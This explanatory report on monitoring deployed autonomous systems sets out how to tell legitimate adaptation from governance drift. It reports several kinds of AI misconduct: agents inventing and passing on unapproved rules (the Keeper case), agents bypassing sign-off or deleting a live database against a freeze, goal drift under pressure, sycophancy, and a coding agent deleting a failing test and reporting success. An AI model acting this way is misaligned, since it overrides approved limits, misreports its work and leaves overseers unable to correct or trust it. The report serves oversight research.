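# Telling legitimate adaptation from governance drift in deployed autonomous systems: what explanations can do

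## The problem of judging why an autonomous system's performance has changed

An autonomous system is a machine or software agent that chooses its own actions under the supervision of a person who does not approve each step. Examples include warehouse robots, programs that move hire bikes between docking stations, and software agents that research markets. Many of these systems change their behaviour after deployment, because their designers built them to adjust to conditions or because they continue to learn. When a system's results also change, the supervisor has to judge why. Conditions may have changed while the system still pursues the goals its owners approved, within the limits they set. Or the system may have started to pursue different goals, or to treat a limit as optional. The owners would want to leave the system alone in the first case and correct it in the second, but the performance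 figures can be identical in both.

### The system, its supervisor and explanations

A system's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. Engineers may write a policy by hand or let a program learn one. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) worked with a policy that moves bikes around a five-station simulation of New York's bike-share scheme. They trained it by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program tries actions and shifts toward those that bring more reward. At each step the policy takes in 38 facts, including the number of bikes at each station and the type of day, and outputs three numbers: the station to take bikes from, the station to send them to, and how many to move, up to ten.

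The objective is what the system's choices aim at, including the weight given to each of several goals. In the bike simulation the reward formula makes the weights explicit:

R = −100 × (bike shortage) − 0.01 × (bikes moved)

One missing bike therefore counts as much as 10,000 bikes moved. If the weight on moving bikes rose from 0.01 to 200, moving a bike would be penalized more than being one bike short, and a policy trained on the formula would leave most shortages unfilled. Enough benefit can outweigh this penalty, whereas the system must respect a constraint no matter how much breaking it would serve the objective.

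Training makes a policy follow its written objective only approximately, and later learning can move the policy away from it. A supervisor cares about the objective the system actually acts on, but when the policy is a neural network, nobody can read that objective directly from the network.

*ActivFORMS* (2019), a paper on engineering self-adaptive software, defines the environment as the part of the outside world that a system interacts with and where its effects appear. An environment shift is a change in the conditions or inputs the system encounters, not in the system itself.

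*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, describes people as in the loop when they approve each action, on the loop when they watch a stream of actions, and out of the loop when they receive a summary afterwards. The supervisor of an autonomous system is on the loop. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out that some overseers halt or override single outputs as they occur, while others study days or weeks of aggregate data and retrain or redesign the system. A slow change in what a system pursues will seldom show in any single action, so detecting it falls mostly to the people who study the aggregate data.

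Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that an overseer needs causal power over the system, self-control, fitting intentions and epistemic access, by which they mean enough knowledge of the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. A stop button provides causal power, and they suggest that explanations may improve epistemic access.

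Broadly, an explanation is information given to a person about why the system acted, or changed how it acts. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 studies and found a definition of explainability, even an implicit one, in only 56. The paper's own definition is narrower. It requires an explanation of behaviour to give the important features that led to it, at least one reason, and the steps that shaped it, so a bare ranking of inputs by importance does not qualify. An explanation can have all three parts and still name the wrong reason. A faithful explanation names the factors that actually produced the behaviour.

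### Legitimate adaptation and governance drift

Legitimate adaptation is a change in behaviour that responds to changed conditions and stays within the approved objectives and constraints. Governance drift occurs when the objectives or constraints a system acts on move away, usually gradually, from those its overseers approved. Both definitions depend on an approved baseline, which is a record of the objectives, constraints, permitted changes and reference behaviour that people use to judge later behaviour.

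A learning policy changes all the time, and it may change a great deal while serving the same ends, so neither definition depends on whether the policy changed. Drift is a change in objectives that nobody approved. If the owners decide to give more weight to saving energy and record that decision, a system that follows it has not drifted. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes cases of drift among language-model agents in a simulated stock market.

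The term "governance drift" has no settled definition. Non-Human & AI Identity Journal's glossary entry *Runtime Governance Drift* comes close to the sense above, describing it as the gap between what policy allows an AI system to do and what the system does once it is running. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) covers the half that concerns constraints. It describes "constraint drift", in which a rule may remain in the instructions but no longer governs the action that matters. In one of the paper's examples, an order not to delete files outside one module becomes, after a few summaries, an order to clean up irrelevant files.

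Other writers use the term differently. *From Model Drift to Governance Drift*, a community post on the European Commission's Futurium site, lists six kinds of drift, only one of which occurs within the AI system. The rest concern people and organisations: criteria for judgment change, intended uses widen, institutions reinterpret their rules, shared terms lose their meaning, and responsibility shifts between humans and machines. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) presents the Governance Drift Toolkit, software that monitors for decay in the evidence that justifies automated credit and fraud decisions. *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a benchmark for robots and other embodied agents, uses "drift" for changes in running conditions, such as failing sensors or rising delays, and tests whether the agent still respects its constraints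 under them. This is nearly the reverse of governance drift, because the constraints are supposed to stay the same while the conditions change.

The organisational sense matters to the supervisor because, if the people who approve a system have quietly relaxed their own standards, they may rewrite the baseline to match whatever the system now does. A supervisor who compares the system with that baseline will then find nothing wrong.

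Using "drift" loosely for any change in behaviour causes a different confusion. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly describes an illustrative research agent that passes review but, six weeks later, sends more of its queries to secondary search services, sounds certain about ambiguous questions and leaves out conflicting evidence. No attacker is involved and no model weights have changed. The article calls all of this drift, but accepts that some drift is legitimate adaptation. Under the narrower definition, these changes would not all be classed the same way. Heavier use of secondary sources might be a sound response if the primary ones were out of date, but it is hard to think of a change in the market that would justify leaving out conflicting evidence.

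### One figure, several causes

A hypothetical company runs a fleet of delivery robots in a city. It has approved two goals, punctuality and low energy use, with a set weighting between them. It has also approved one constraint, that the robots stay at least one metre from pedestrians. A supervisor watches the fleet but does not approve routes, and the routing policy keeps learning from each day's trips. In the month that roadworks begin, on-time deliveries fall from 95% to 86%. The roadworks are the obvious cause to consider, but the policy was also learning throughout that month, so the timing fits either explanation.

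A little arithmetic, with numbers as invented as the fleet, shows how both causes can produce the same late parcel. Suppose a robot can make a trip fast, arriving on time and using 10 units of energy, or slowly, arriving five minutes late and using 6. The policy picks the trip with the lower cost, where

cost = w × (minutes late) + (energy used)

and w is the weight on punctuality. The company approved w = 1. The fast trip then costs 10 and the slow one 5 + 6 = 11, so the robot goes fast. Now let the roadworks, with their stops and restarts, raise the energy for the fast trip to 12. The slow trip is cheaper at 11, and the parcel arrives late although w has not moved. Suppose instead that the streets are clear and that learning has pulled w down to 0.7. The slow trip costs 3.5 + 6 = 9.5 against 10 for the fast one, and the parcel is late again.

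With the roadworks in place, the robot takes the slow trip at any weight below 1.2. On this trip, a robot that has kept the approved weight behaves exactly like one whose weight has fallen to 0.7. The roadworks and a fall in the weight may also both be causes of the slow trip.

Drift does not always lower the figure. The roadworks narrow the pavements, so a robot saves time if it squeezes past people at 60 centimetres instead of waiting for a clear metre. If the learning process rewards punctual arrival and only modestly penalises coming close to people, the invented fleet may climb back to 95% by giving up its one-metre constraint. Li and colleagues call this utility-induced drift, in which task success improves because the system treats a constraint as something it can trade off against the task. Their example is a coding agent that deletes a failing test and then reports success.

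| What happened in the invented fleet | On-time deliveries | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Roadworks make fast trips costlier; weight and one-metre gap hold | Fall to 86% | Legitimate adaptation |
| Learning shifts the weight toward saving energy; roadworks matter little | Fall to 86% | Governance drift |
| Roadworks delay the robots, which make up time by passing closer to people | Stay at 95% | Governance drift |
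| Robots pass closer to people on streets without roadworks | Rise above 95% | Governance drift |

A steady performance figure can also hide a change in the environment. *ARC-2* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a company preprint on governing robots after deployment, describes a robot whose model and task performance stay the same while its surroundings move away from the conditions under which it was certified. Eide and Holt propose narrowing a system's authority, re-evaluating it or suspending it when the system itself has departed from the baseline. When the environment has departed instead, the old baseline is no longer a valid reference, so they propose certifying the system again or revising the stated conditions the approval covers. In the invented city, roadworks might leave a pavement too narrow for any robot to pass a pedestrian at one metre. A robot that stopped there would be obeying its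 constraint, and the company would have to reconsider where it had approved the robots to go.

### The adaptation loop

Software engineers met an earlier form of this problem. In 2001 IBM warned that computing systems were becoming too complex for people to manage. *The Vision of Autonomic Computing* (Kephart and Chess, 2003) described systems that would manage themselves once administrators had given them high-level objectives. In this design, each component has a manager that runs a loop of monitoring, analysing, planning and executing, using a shared store of knowledge. Self-adaptive software still commonly follows this loop.

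The monitoring step gathers data on the system and its environment and updates the shared knowledge. The analysis step determines whether the system needs to change. *Applying Machine Learning in Self-Adaptive Systems* (2021) describes the planning step as choosing the available configuration that best meets the adaptation goals and drawing up a plan to reach it. The execution step then carries out the plan. In the invented fleet, monitoring would record trip times and battery use, analysis would find that one street had become slow, planning would compare a detour with a slower trip, and execution would send the robots the new route.

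People set the goals that the loop uses to rank its options. Kephart and Chess call these goals and constraints "policies", a different sense of the word from the one above. They warned that self-management would greatly magnify the consequences of any mistake in specifying these goals and constraints, and that people would find such mistakes very hard to trace because goals affect behaviour only indirectly.

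Researchers soon asked how a system could explain its own adaptations. Bencomo, Welsh and colleagues believed they were the first to discuss this question for self-adaptive systems. Their 2012 paper, *Self-explanation in Adaptive Systems*, gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that must keep energy costs low and avoid tripping people. These goals conflict because cleaning at night is cheap, but someone may get up and fall over the robot. The designers assume that this risk is negligible and have the robot test the assumption as it works. If its sensors detect a knock or a sudden light, it switches to cleaning by day when the flat is empty, although energy then costs more.

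After a while the owners notice that their bills are higher than they expected. The explanation is that the robot must avoid tripping people and that the occupants keep waking and turning on lights. The robot's behaviour has not drifted. The owners understand this but still dislike the bills, so they ask for a change. The developers alter the software so that the robot tries again the next night before it gives up on night cleaning. This is an approved change of behaviour, made because the owners learned from the explanation which trade-off they were paying for.

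Bencomo and colleagues summarize an explanation as "why = {what, how, history}", meaning what the system achieved, how it did so, and which past events led it there. They applied this idea to GridStix, a network of battery-powered river sensors that predicts floods, in a simulator built from months of field data. At 30% cloud cover, a version that could revise its designers' assumptions ran for about 250 hours, compared with about 180 for the original. The recorded history showed that the gain came from switching from Wi-Fi to Bluetooth when the river was high. The designers had ruled out Bluetooth as too risky in those conditions, but the monitoring data had contradicted them. An operator who saw only the switch could easily have mistaken it for a fault.

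These explanations were possible because designers had written the goals, assumptions and alternative strategies into a model that the system consulted as it ran. A learned routing policy has no such model. Beyer and colleagues judged that only 24 of their 105 studies concerned systems able to explain their own behaviour while running, and many of those were concepts or early prototypes. According to another O'Reilly article, teams that cannot see how an AI agent reaches its decisions cannot tell acceptable variation from drift.

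### Two ways to be wrong

A supervisor who cannot tell legitimate adaptation from drift may leave drift alone. In the invented fleet, this happens when the supervisor blames the roadworks for late parcels that were caused by a changed weight, or accepts a recovery to 95% without checking how close the robots now pass to people. The opposite error, over-intervention, is stopping, overriding or resetting a system whose behaviour was legitimate. If the roadworks were to blame, restoring last month's routing policy would be over-intervention, and it would discard what the robots had learned about the altered streets.

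Sterz and colleagues review research in which some overseers rely too heavily on automated systems and miss their mistakes, while others trust the systems too little, or themselves too much, and override accurate outputs. Long supervision of a system that is usually right encourages complacency in experts as well as novices, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* notes that training does little to prevent it. The most demanding standard that Gaube and colleagues set for oversight accordingly requires the overseer both to intervene on faulty outputs and to leave a well-functioning system alone.

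Supervisors cannot meet that standard just by being more cautious. If they require less evidence before they act, they will catch more drift but also interrupt more legitimate adaptation. The amount of evidence they require is their decision threshold, and the right level depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Their sensitivity is how well they can tell drift from legitimate adaptation, regardless of where that threshold is set. An explanation that merely reassures or alarms a supervisor moves the threshold, which makes one kind of error rarer and the other more common. To make both rarer, an explanation has to help the supervisor tell whether the system's performance changed because a weight was changed or because a street was dug up.

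## How objectives and constraints drift, and what is mistaken for drift

Parcels may be late for reasons other than roadworks or a changed weight. The routing policy may not have learned that a street has closed, may have had a slightly wrong goal since its first day in service, or may be running on faulty equipment. These causes need different remedies. Restoring last month's policy would undo a recent change in the weight but would not fix a goal that was already wrong last month.

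### Goal drift under pressure

The most direct evidence that an agent's objective can drift comes from experiments on language models, text-generating programs that developers turn into agents by giving them tools. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had such agents manage a fictional firm's portfolio in a simulated stock market. Each agent's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before anything else, gave it one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. Every simulated quarter, the agent saw new prices and could buy or sell shares. It also received messages that favoured the other goal, such as news of competitors' success and emails from unhappy investors, but these contained no instruction to change its goal.

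The researchers judged each agent by its trades, because a language model's account of its own motives may be false. They first ran the agent without pressure and recorded what share of its available money went into stocks that suited its goal. Then they ran it under pressure and took the difference:

drift = (share invested in line with the goal, without pressure) − (same share, under pressure)

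An agent whose adherence to its goal fell from 80% without pressure to 60% under pressure scored 0.2, out of a maximum of 1. An agent that kept to its goal more closely under pressure scored 0. The run without pressure serves the same purpose as the reference behaviour in an approved baseline.

All four models drifted when the system prompt simply stated the goal. Drift scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to cut emissions and from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to make money. The more capable models drifted more on the profit goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o both scored above 0.9, while the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini scored between 0.5 and 0.6. Drift fell in all four models when the prompt also told the agent to ignore every other goal. The most effective pressure appealed to qualities that developers train into these models. An email arguing that higher profits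 would help pension funds caused more drift than a blunt demand did.

A harder test required the agents to change course by themselves. Their goal was to cut emissions, but the prompt told them to pursue profit first and switch back once the fund reached a certain size. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the agents drifted. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still bought the right stocks after 64 quarters, when its record exceeded 90,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). Across the models, the agents drifted more through inaction than through action, as they were more likely to keep old high-emission stocks than to buy new ones. A supervisor who looks only at new actions would miss the drift through inaction.

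To look for the mechanism, Arike and colleagues then replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions alone does not explain it. When they replaced the agent's past replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents tend to copy the pattern of their earlier actions, although the researchers treat the result as only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. The model's parameters stayed fixed throughout these runs and only its context grew. If the researchers are right, a supervisor cannot rule out drift by confirming that the model is unchanged.

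The agents' statements about their goals were consistent with their drift scores. Asked at the end what goal it was following, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong one, while GPT-4o mini did so in most runs. This is encouraging for detecting drift by asking agents about their goals, but the simulation offered only two mutually exclusive goals and applied constant pressure. Arike and colleagues consider such conditions unlikely in a real deployment, so the scores show that drift can happen but are weak evidence of how often it does.

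### Drift inherited from an earlier record

The 2026 follow-up, *Inherited Goal Drift*, put newer models into the same market. Under pressure alone, they barely drifted from the profit goal over 30 quarters. Each model then took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, along with the record of 30 quarters in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash carried on in the same direction and generally drifted further. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason at length before acting usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal.

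Only GPT-5.1 also recovered consistently when the inherited record contained a long temporary phase. Most of the other models spent new money correctly but left the inherited holdings alone. Confusion about the instructions may explain some of this, since a more explicit prompt returned GPT-5-mini to full compliance in the simpler handover. The effect of an inherited record also changed greatly when the researchers moved from the stock market to a simulated emergency room.

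A model can therefore pass a drift test in which it starts with a clean record and still drift in a deployment where it takes over another agent's work. The same could happen in the invented delivery fleet if the company replaced a drifted routing policy with a fresh one and let the new policy learn from last month's trips, which include robots squeezing past pedestrians.

### Adaptation as a route to drift

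In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sorted 695 documented real-world incidents from two public repositories into 12 overlapping kinds of failure. They found "accumulated behavioral drift" in 56, where repeated interaction moved an agent away from its intended role or from what its user currently wanted. In 43 of the 56, a person was involved at each of the agent's contributions. The drift in those 43 most often came from adaptation, in which the agent carried material from past exchanges into later ones. In the other 13, the agents did more on their own.

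Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which belongs to the larger group, adapted to its users' messages and was producing racist abuse within sixteen hours of release. In one of the more autonomous cases, a Claude agent ran an office vending business. Over three weeks, customers talked it into discounts, free goods and finally prices of zero, until the business went broke. The counts cover only publicly reported incidents, so they cannot show how common drift is. The category is also broader than governance drift, because a user's wishes can change while the approved objective stays the same.

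Constraints can weaken without any learning. Wang, Zhu and colleagues found 44 incidents in which permission given for one purpose was extended to another. In one, Amazon's coding agent Kiro took on an engineer's elevated access when it was assigned to fix a bug. The access let Kiro bypass the two-person sign-off that production changes normally required, although the rule still applied to everyone else. Kiro then took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours.

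Legitimate adaptation and drift often arise in the same way, so finding that a system has adapted to its surroundings does not rule out drift. Tay and the vending agent were both responding to the people around them, as their designers intended. In the invented fleet, one daily learning process produces both the useful detours around the roadworks and the closer passes, so switching it off would stop both.

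A company's retraining can move an objective in much the same way. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost any idea. It even supported delusions, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

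OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account. The update had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. As with the delivery robots, the weight given to an objective had shifted, but on a much larger scale, and the usual measures did not reveal it. Automated evaluations looked good and users in a trial liked the model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

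Early use showed that the behaviour went against OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, which discourages sycophancy. The evidence about the cause is weaker, and OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment. OpenAI had approved the update but not the objective it produced. An approved change logged around when the drift began may be the source of the drift, but a supervisor should not treat approval of the change as permission for the drift.

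### Agents that fail to adapt

A system's results will also worsen if conditions change but its policy still fits the old conditions, even though its objective has not changed.

To measure this problem, Wang, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents a series of simulated decisions in finance, healthcare, cybersecurity and manufacturing in *AdaExploreBench*. In each case the agent saw a set of numbers and chose one of four actions of increasing strength. A hidden rule determined which action was best. The agent could test cases of its own design to discover the rule, and it learned how well its choices had worked. Partway through, the rule changed without notice. It replaced one of the numbers it used with another and reversed the effect of a third. The researchers call this "rule drift", but in this report's terms it is an environment shift.

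The researchers scored the agents on a scale where random choice earns 0% on average and perfect choice earns 100%. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest of the eight models at 67%, followed by GPT-6 Sol at 62%. They also scored how accurately each agent identified what had changed in the rule. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached 64%, GPT-6 Sol 48% and GPT-6 Luna only 10%.

Keeping the rule fixed raised the average score by 6.2 percentage points, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash gained 14.7. Outdated knowledge therefore accounts for part of the shortfall, but not all of it, since the weakest models gained less than one point. They had hardly learned the first rule, so they had little to unlearn.

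In the invented fleet, a policy with this weakness would keep sending robots down a street closed by roadworks, because its travel-time estimates date from before the closure. Its routes would be the same as last month's, whereas a lower weight on punctuality, which the late parcels might suggest, would have changed some of them. Restoring the old policy would not help, because the robots are in effect still using it and need current information about the streets.

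Agents can show the same inertia after an approved change of objective. In one experiment in *Inherited Goal Drift*, the researchers changed the goal in the system prompt from higher profit to lower emissions after 15 quarters. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, but Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Someone comparing those two models' trades with the new prompt would see a departure from the approved goal and might look for the week in which the agents had changed, even though the agents had been pursuing profit all along.

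### Goals that were wrong from the start

A policy may also have learned the wrong goal in training and behaved well only because conditions never exposed the difference. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the outset. It was rewarded for each correct visit and penalised for each wrong one. During training an expert bot visited the spheres in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it.

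The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed it too, steering skilfully around obstacles while repeatedly collecting penalties, even though it could observe each one. Its designers had wanted it to visit the spheres in the right order, but its behaviour fitted the goal of following its partner. The two goals had called for the same actions throughout training.

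Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which the agent's abilities carry over to new conditions but the intended goal does not. They distinguish it from a loss of ability, which they saw when they turned the agent's view of the world upside down and it got stuck near the top of the map. Competent pursuit of a wrong goal can do more damage than such a breakdown, because an agent that did nothing would have avoided the penalties.

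Goal misgeneralisation can look just like drift to a supervisor. Conditions change, and a system with a good record begins to work steadily toward something nobody asked for. Suppose the invented robots had learned to follow the main stream of pedestrians, which usually took a quick route before the roadworks. When the roadworks sent the pedestrians on a long diversion, the robots would follow them. Restoring last month's policy would not help, because it has the same flaw.

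More varied training might help. In another experiment, an agent had to collect apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained only on short episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, while agents trained on longer episodes switched to apples. It is difficult to discover the wrong goal before conditions expose it, and doing so takes tests designed for that purpose.

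A wrong initial goal is harder to tell from drift when a system never stops learning. Shah and colleagues let an agent learn continually in a small world where it earned reward by chopping trees, and where trees grew back more slowly as fewer remained. While the agent was clumsy, chopping faster always earned it more reward. As it improved, its performance reached its best level so far, just before it cleared most of its worlds completely. Its reward then stayed near zero for a long time before it learned to leave some trees standing. The agent's own improvement had changed the environment, without any outside intervention.

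### Technical faults and changes by the supplier

Many deployed agents depend on a model that another company runs, and their supervisors see little of what that company does. When Claude's answers deteriorated in August 2025, some users suspected that Anthropic was lowering the quality on purpose. According to *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), the company responded that it never reduces quality because of demand, the time of day or server load.

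Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the trouble to three bugs. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 at first, and 16% in the worst hour after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic. The second occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and sometimes discarded the most probable next word.

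The evidence for the compiler bug was strong. Engineers isolated a small piece of code that gave wrong results on the affected type of chip and correct results on ordinary processors. For Sonnet 4, they could not reproduce the bug but reversed the change as a precaution. Anthropic's regular evaluations had missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. User reports had been contradictory because each bug produced different symptoms on different platforms. For a supervisor, this pattern suggests that a problem that occurs on particular machines, whatever the task, is more likely to be a fault than a change of objective.

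Complaints returned in spring 2026, this time about the programming tool Claude Code. Fortune (2026) reported that users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response and that some had cancelled their subscriptions. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three separate changes were responsible:

| Date of change | What Anthropic changed | Why quality fell |
|---|---|---|
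| 4 March | Lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays | A deliberate trade of quality for speed |
| 26 March | Cleared old reasoning from sessions left idle for an hour | A bug cleared it again at every later turn |
| 16 April | Told the model to keep its messages short | The limits hurt its coding more than tests had shown |

Only the change of 26 March contained a bug, which left Claude working, in Anthropic's words, "increasingly without memory of why it had chosen to do what it was doing". Such an agent could easily seem to have lost interest in its task. Anthropic confirmed that developers who called the model directly did not have this problem, so the cause was in the product around the model. To test the instruction about short messages, engineers removed lines of the prompt one at a time and found a 3% drop on one evaluation. Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three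 changes by 20 April.

The change of 4 March doesn't fit neatly into any of the categories. Anthropic chose it, announced it in the product and later called it the wrong trade-off. Nothing had drifted from Anthropic's own baseline. But a customer who had approved the tool at its earlier setting now had a system that traded quality against speed differently, and had not agreed to that change unless somebody noticed the announcement.

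Two months later, in June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that weakened the model's help with some kinds of AI development. The technical document published with the model disclosed the safeguards, but users had no sign of when they applied. *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (Breunig, 2026) attributes much of the later distrust of Anthropic among AI developers to this decision, which the company soon reversed.

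In November 2026 a new wave of users accused Claude of sabotaging their work. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Insists Claude Isn’t Secretly Sabotaging Code As Dating App Posts Receipts* (2026) reports one case from the dating company Keeper, whose chief executive published an account based on its logs. By that account, Keeper's staff told Claude to keep every preference members had stated about looks unless it reduced accuracy. A helper agent then labelled ethnicity a protected trait, and another added skin tone. A third agent deleted the skin-tone preferences as a bug fix, and weeks later a different agent applied the same rule to a new task.

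Anthropic denied that it had trained Claude to sabotage work. A spokesman blamed overcaution, in which Claude "gets overly attached to rules it makes for itself during long-running tasks". If he is right, the Keeper case is an unusual kind of drift, because the agents acquired a constraint nobody had approved and passed it on, much as the simulated traders passed on a goal.

The evidence is inconclusive. Keeper's chief executive had asked a rival model to look for sabotage, which encouraged it to find some. One outsider he invited to check the logs pointed out that Claude had told an engineer about the deletion and that a line in the summary of the code also mentioned it. Other users got Claude to confess by questioning it, but Breunig argues that a model's apology proves nothing. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила*, his reason is that a model almost always apologises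 after a session goes badly, even if its decision was right.

### Single breaches and drift over time

A single broken rule is not enough to establish drift. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a business founder's live database during an explicit freeze on changes. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. These incidents show that an agent did not respect a limit on one occasion, but not whether it would have respected the same limit a month earlier.

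Only a series of observations can show whether a constraint has drifted. Suppose the company's robots come within one metre of a pedestrian on 2 of every 1,000 passes, and the rate has been the same every week since the launch. The company has a safety problem, and perhaps had one when it approved the fleet, but the constraint has not drifted. If the rate instead rose from 2 per 1,000 in the first month to 5 in the second and 12 in the third, drift is a serious possibility, although narrower pavements could produce the same rise.

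Drift can happen without a breach. Each discount in the vending business may have looked like ordinary customer service. To recognise that the agent had departed from the profit goal, a supervisor would have needed to know what prices it was supposed to charge and what it had charged at the start.

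## Recording what was approved and detecting departures from it

Whether a system has drifted depends on what its owners approved. Suppose the delivery company in the example had told its engineers only that the robots should be "punctual and economical". Weights of 1 and 0.7 on each minute of lateness both fit that description. If learning moves the weight from 1 to 0.7, one supervisor can call the change drift and another legitimate adaptation. More data about the robots won't settle the disagreement, which is about what the company wanted.

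### What the record has to hold

The approved baseline needs to record each objective and its weight. Constraints need a separate list, because a system may breach a limit entered as a penalty if doing so helps it meet its objectives. Permitted changes need bounds, since a clause such as "the policy may learn from experience" would permit almost anything. The record also needs to state the operating conditions under which the approval holds.

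Nobody can read directly from a neural network how much weight it gives each consideration, so the record should include a stored copy of the approved policy and samples of what it did. The record should also name the people who may amend it. Otherwise a supervisor under pressure can remove a discrepancy by editing the record.

A short record for the invented fleet might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
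|---|---|
| Objective | Lowest cost, where cost = 1 × (minutes late) + (energy used) |
| Constraint | At least one metre from every pedestrian |
| Permitted changes | Daily learning may revise travel times and routes. The weight on lateness must stay between 0.9 and 1.1. Detours above 30% of trips require a review |
| Operating conditions | Mapped streets, pavements at least two metres wide, no more than 5% of streets closed |
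| Reference behaviour | First four weeks: 95% on time; 70% of trips direct, 20% by detour, 10% waiting for the way to clear; 2 passes in 1,000 closer than one metre. Stored policy and its choices on 200 test trips |
| Amendments | Head of operations and safety officer together, in writing, with reasons |

Recording the two close passes in 1,000 does not approve them, but it gives the supervisor a starting rate for later comparison.

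The bounds make the baseline a region. Eide and Holt define a system's departure as its distance from the nearest point of that region, so a fleet that sends 25% of its trips by detour has not departed. They concede that no single number captures this distance in practice and that operators will have to rely on a set of stand-in measurements. They also propose that confirmed evidence of a departure would automatically narrow a robot's authority, but only a human review could widen it. A long run of good results would not be enough, because better figures may come from easier tasks or from neglect of something nobody measures. They have not tested the framework on robots.

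### Whether written limits change what agents do

The owners of a language-model agent can put the approved constraints in its prompt. *Intent Drift at SME Scale* (Voroshilov, 2026) measured the effect of this at a fictional Hong Kong asset manager with 38 staff and 415 synthetic contact records. An agent had to email quarterly results to clients. Only 14 of the contacts were eligible, because recipients had to be current clients, count as professional investors and have consented to marketing.

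One version of the prompt listed these three conditions. The other described the agent only as helping with client communications and quarterly reporting. With both prompts, a manager sent six increasingly unhappy messages about the small number of recipients but never gave permission to contact anyone else.

The agent emailed ineligible people in 4 of 15 runs when the conditions were in its prompt, and in 13 of 15 when they were not. In the largest of those runs it emailed 220 people, 131 of whom had no demonstrable consent on file. The paper's abstract reports 2 in 15 rather than 4 in 15 for runs with the conditions, but that result comes from a milder test with three messages.

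A gap this wide is unlikely to be chance, even in 15 runs, but the evidence is narrow. It covers one invented firm and one task, and comes mainly from DeepSeek's chat model, with two incomplete runs on GPT-4o. Voroshilov scored the runs alone and discloses a commercial interest in advising firms on AI governance. The agents with the vague prompt did not strictly drift from their instructions, because those instructions contained no limits. The limits existed only in the law and in what the firm's compliance officer knew.

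The agent did not always keep to the conditions, even when they were written down. In all 15 runs with the fuller prompt, it made at least one search that dropped a condition, although in 11 of them it emailed none of the ineligible people it found. A supervisor who read only the outgoing mail would have missed these searches, and could have missed the breaches too, because each email looked correct on its own.

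Which condition the agent dropped depended on the firm's records. When few clients had consented, it dropped the consent condition in every run, whereas with other data it dropped the investor classification condition. So a supervisor cannot safely monitor only one condition.

The study also shows why reference behaviour matters. In ten runs without pressure, the agent searched correctly, yet one to five recipients per run were still ineligible because duplicate records contradicted each other. Someone who assumed that normal runs had no ineligible recipients would have mistaken the effect of bad data for drift.

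Voroshilov then enforced the conditions in software. The search tool refused queries that went beyond them, a log compared authorised with actual recipients, and a final check examined each email before it was sent. Together with a written purpose, these controls eliminated ineligible contact in all 15 runs. With only the log and the final check, the agent attempted between 2 and 12 ineligible emails per run. The check blocked them all, but two runs ended with no emails sent.

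### Legal tests for permitted change

In the United States, a medical device manufacturer generally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law passed in December 2022 allows the FDA to approve future changes along with the device, in a "predetermined change control plan", so that the manufacturer can make them without new authorisation.

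FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that such a plan have three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Manufacturers do not have to follow the guidance, but they must follow the law it is based on.

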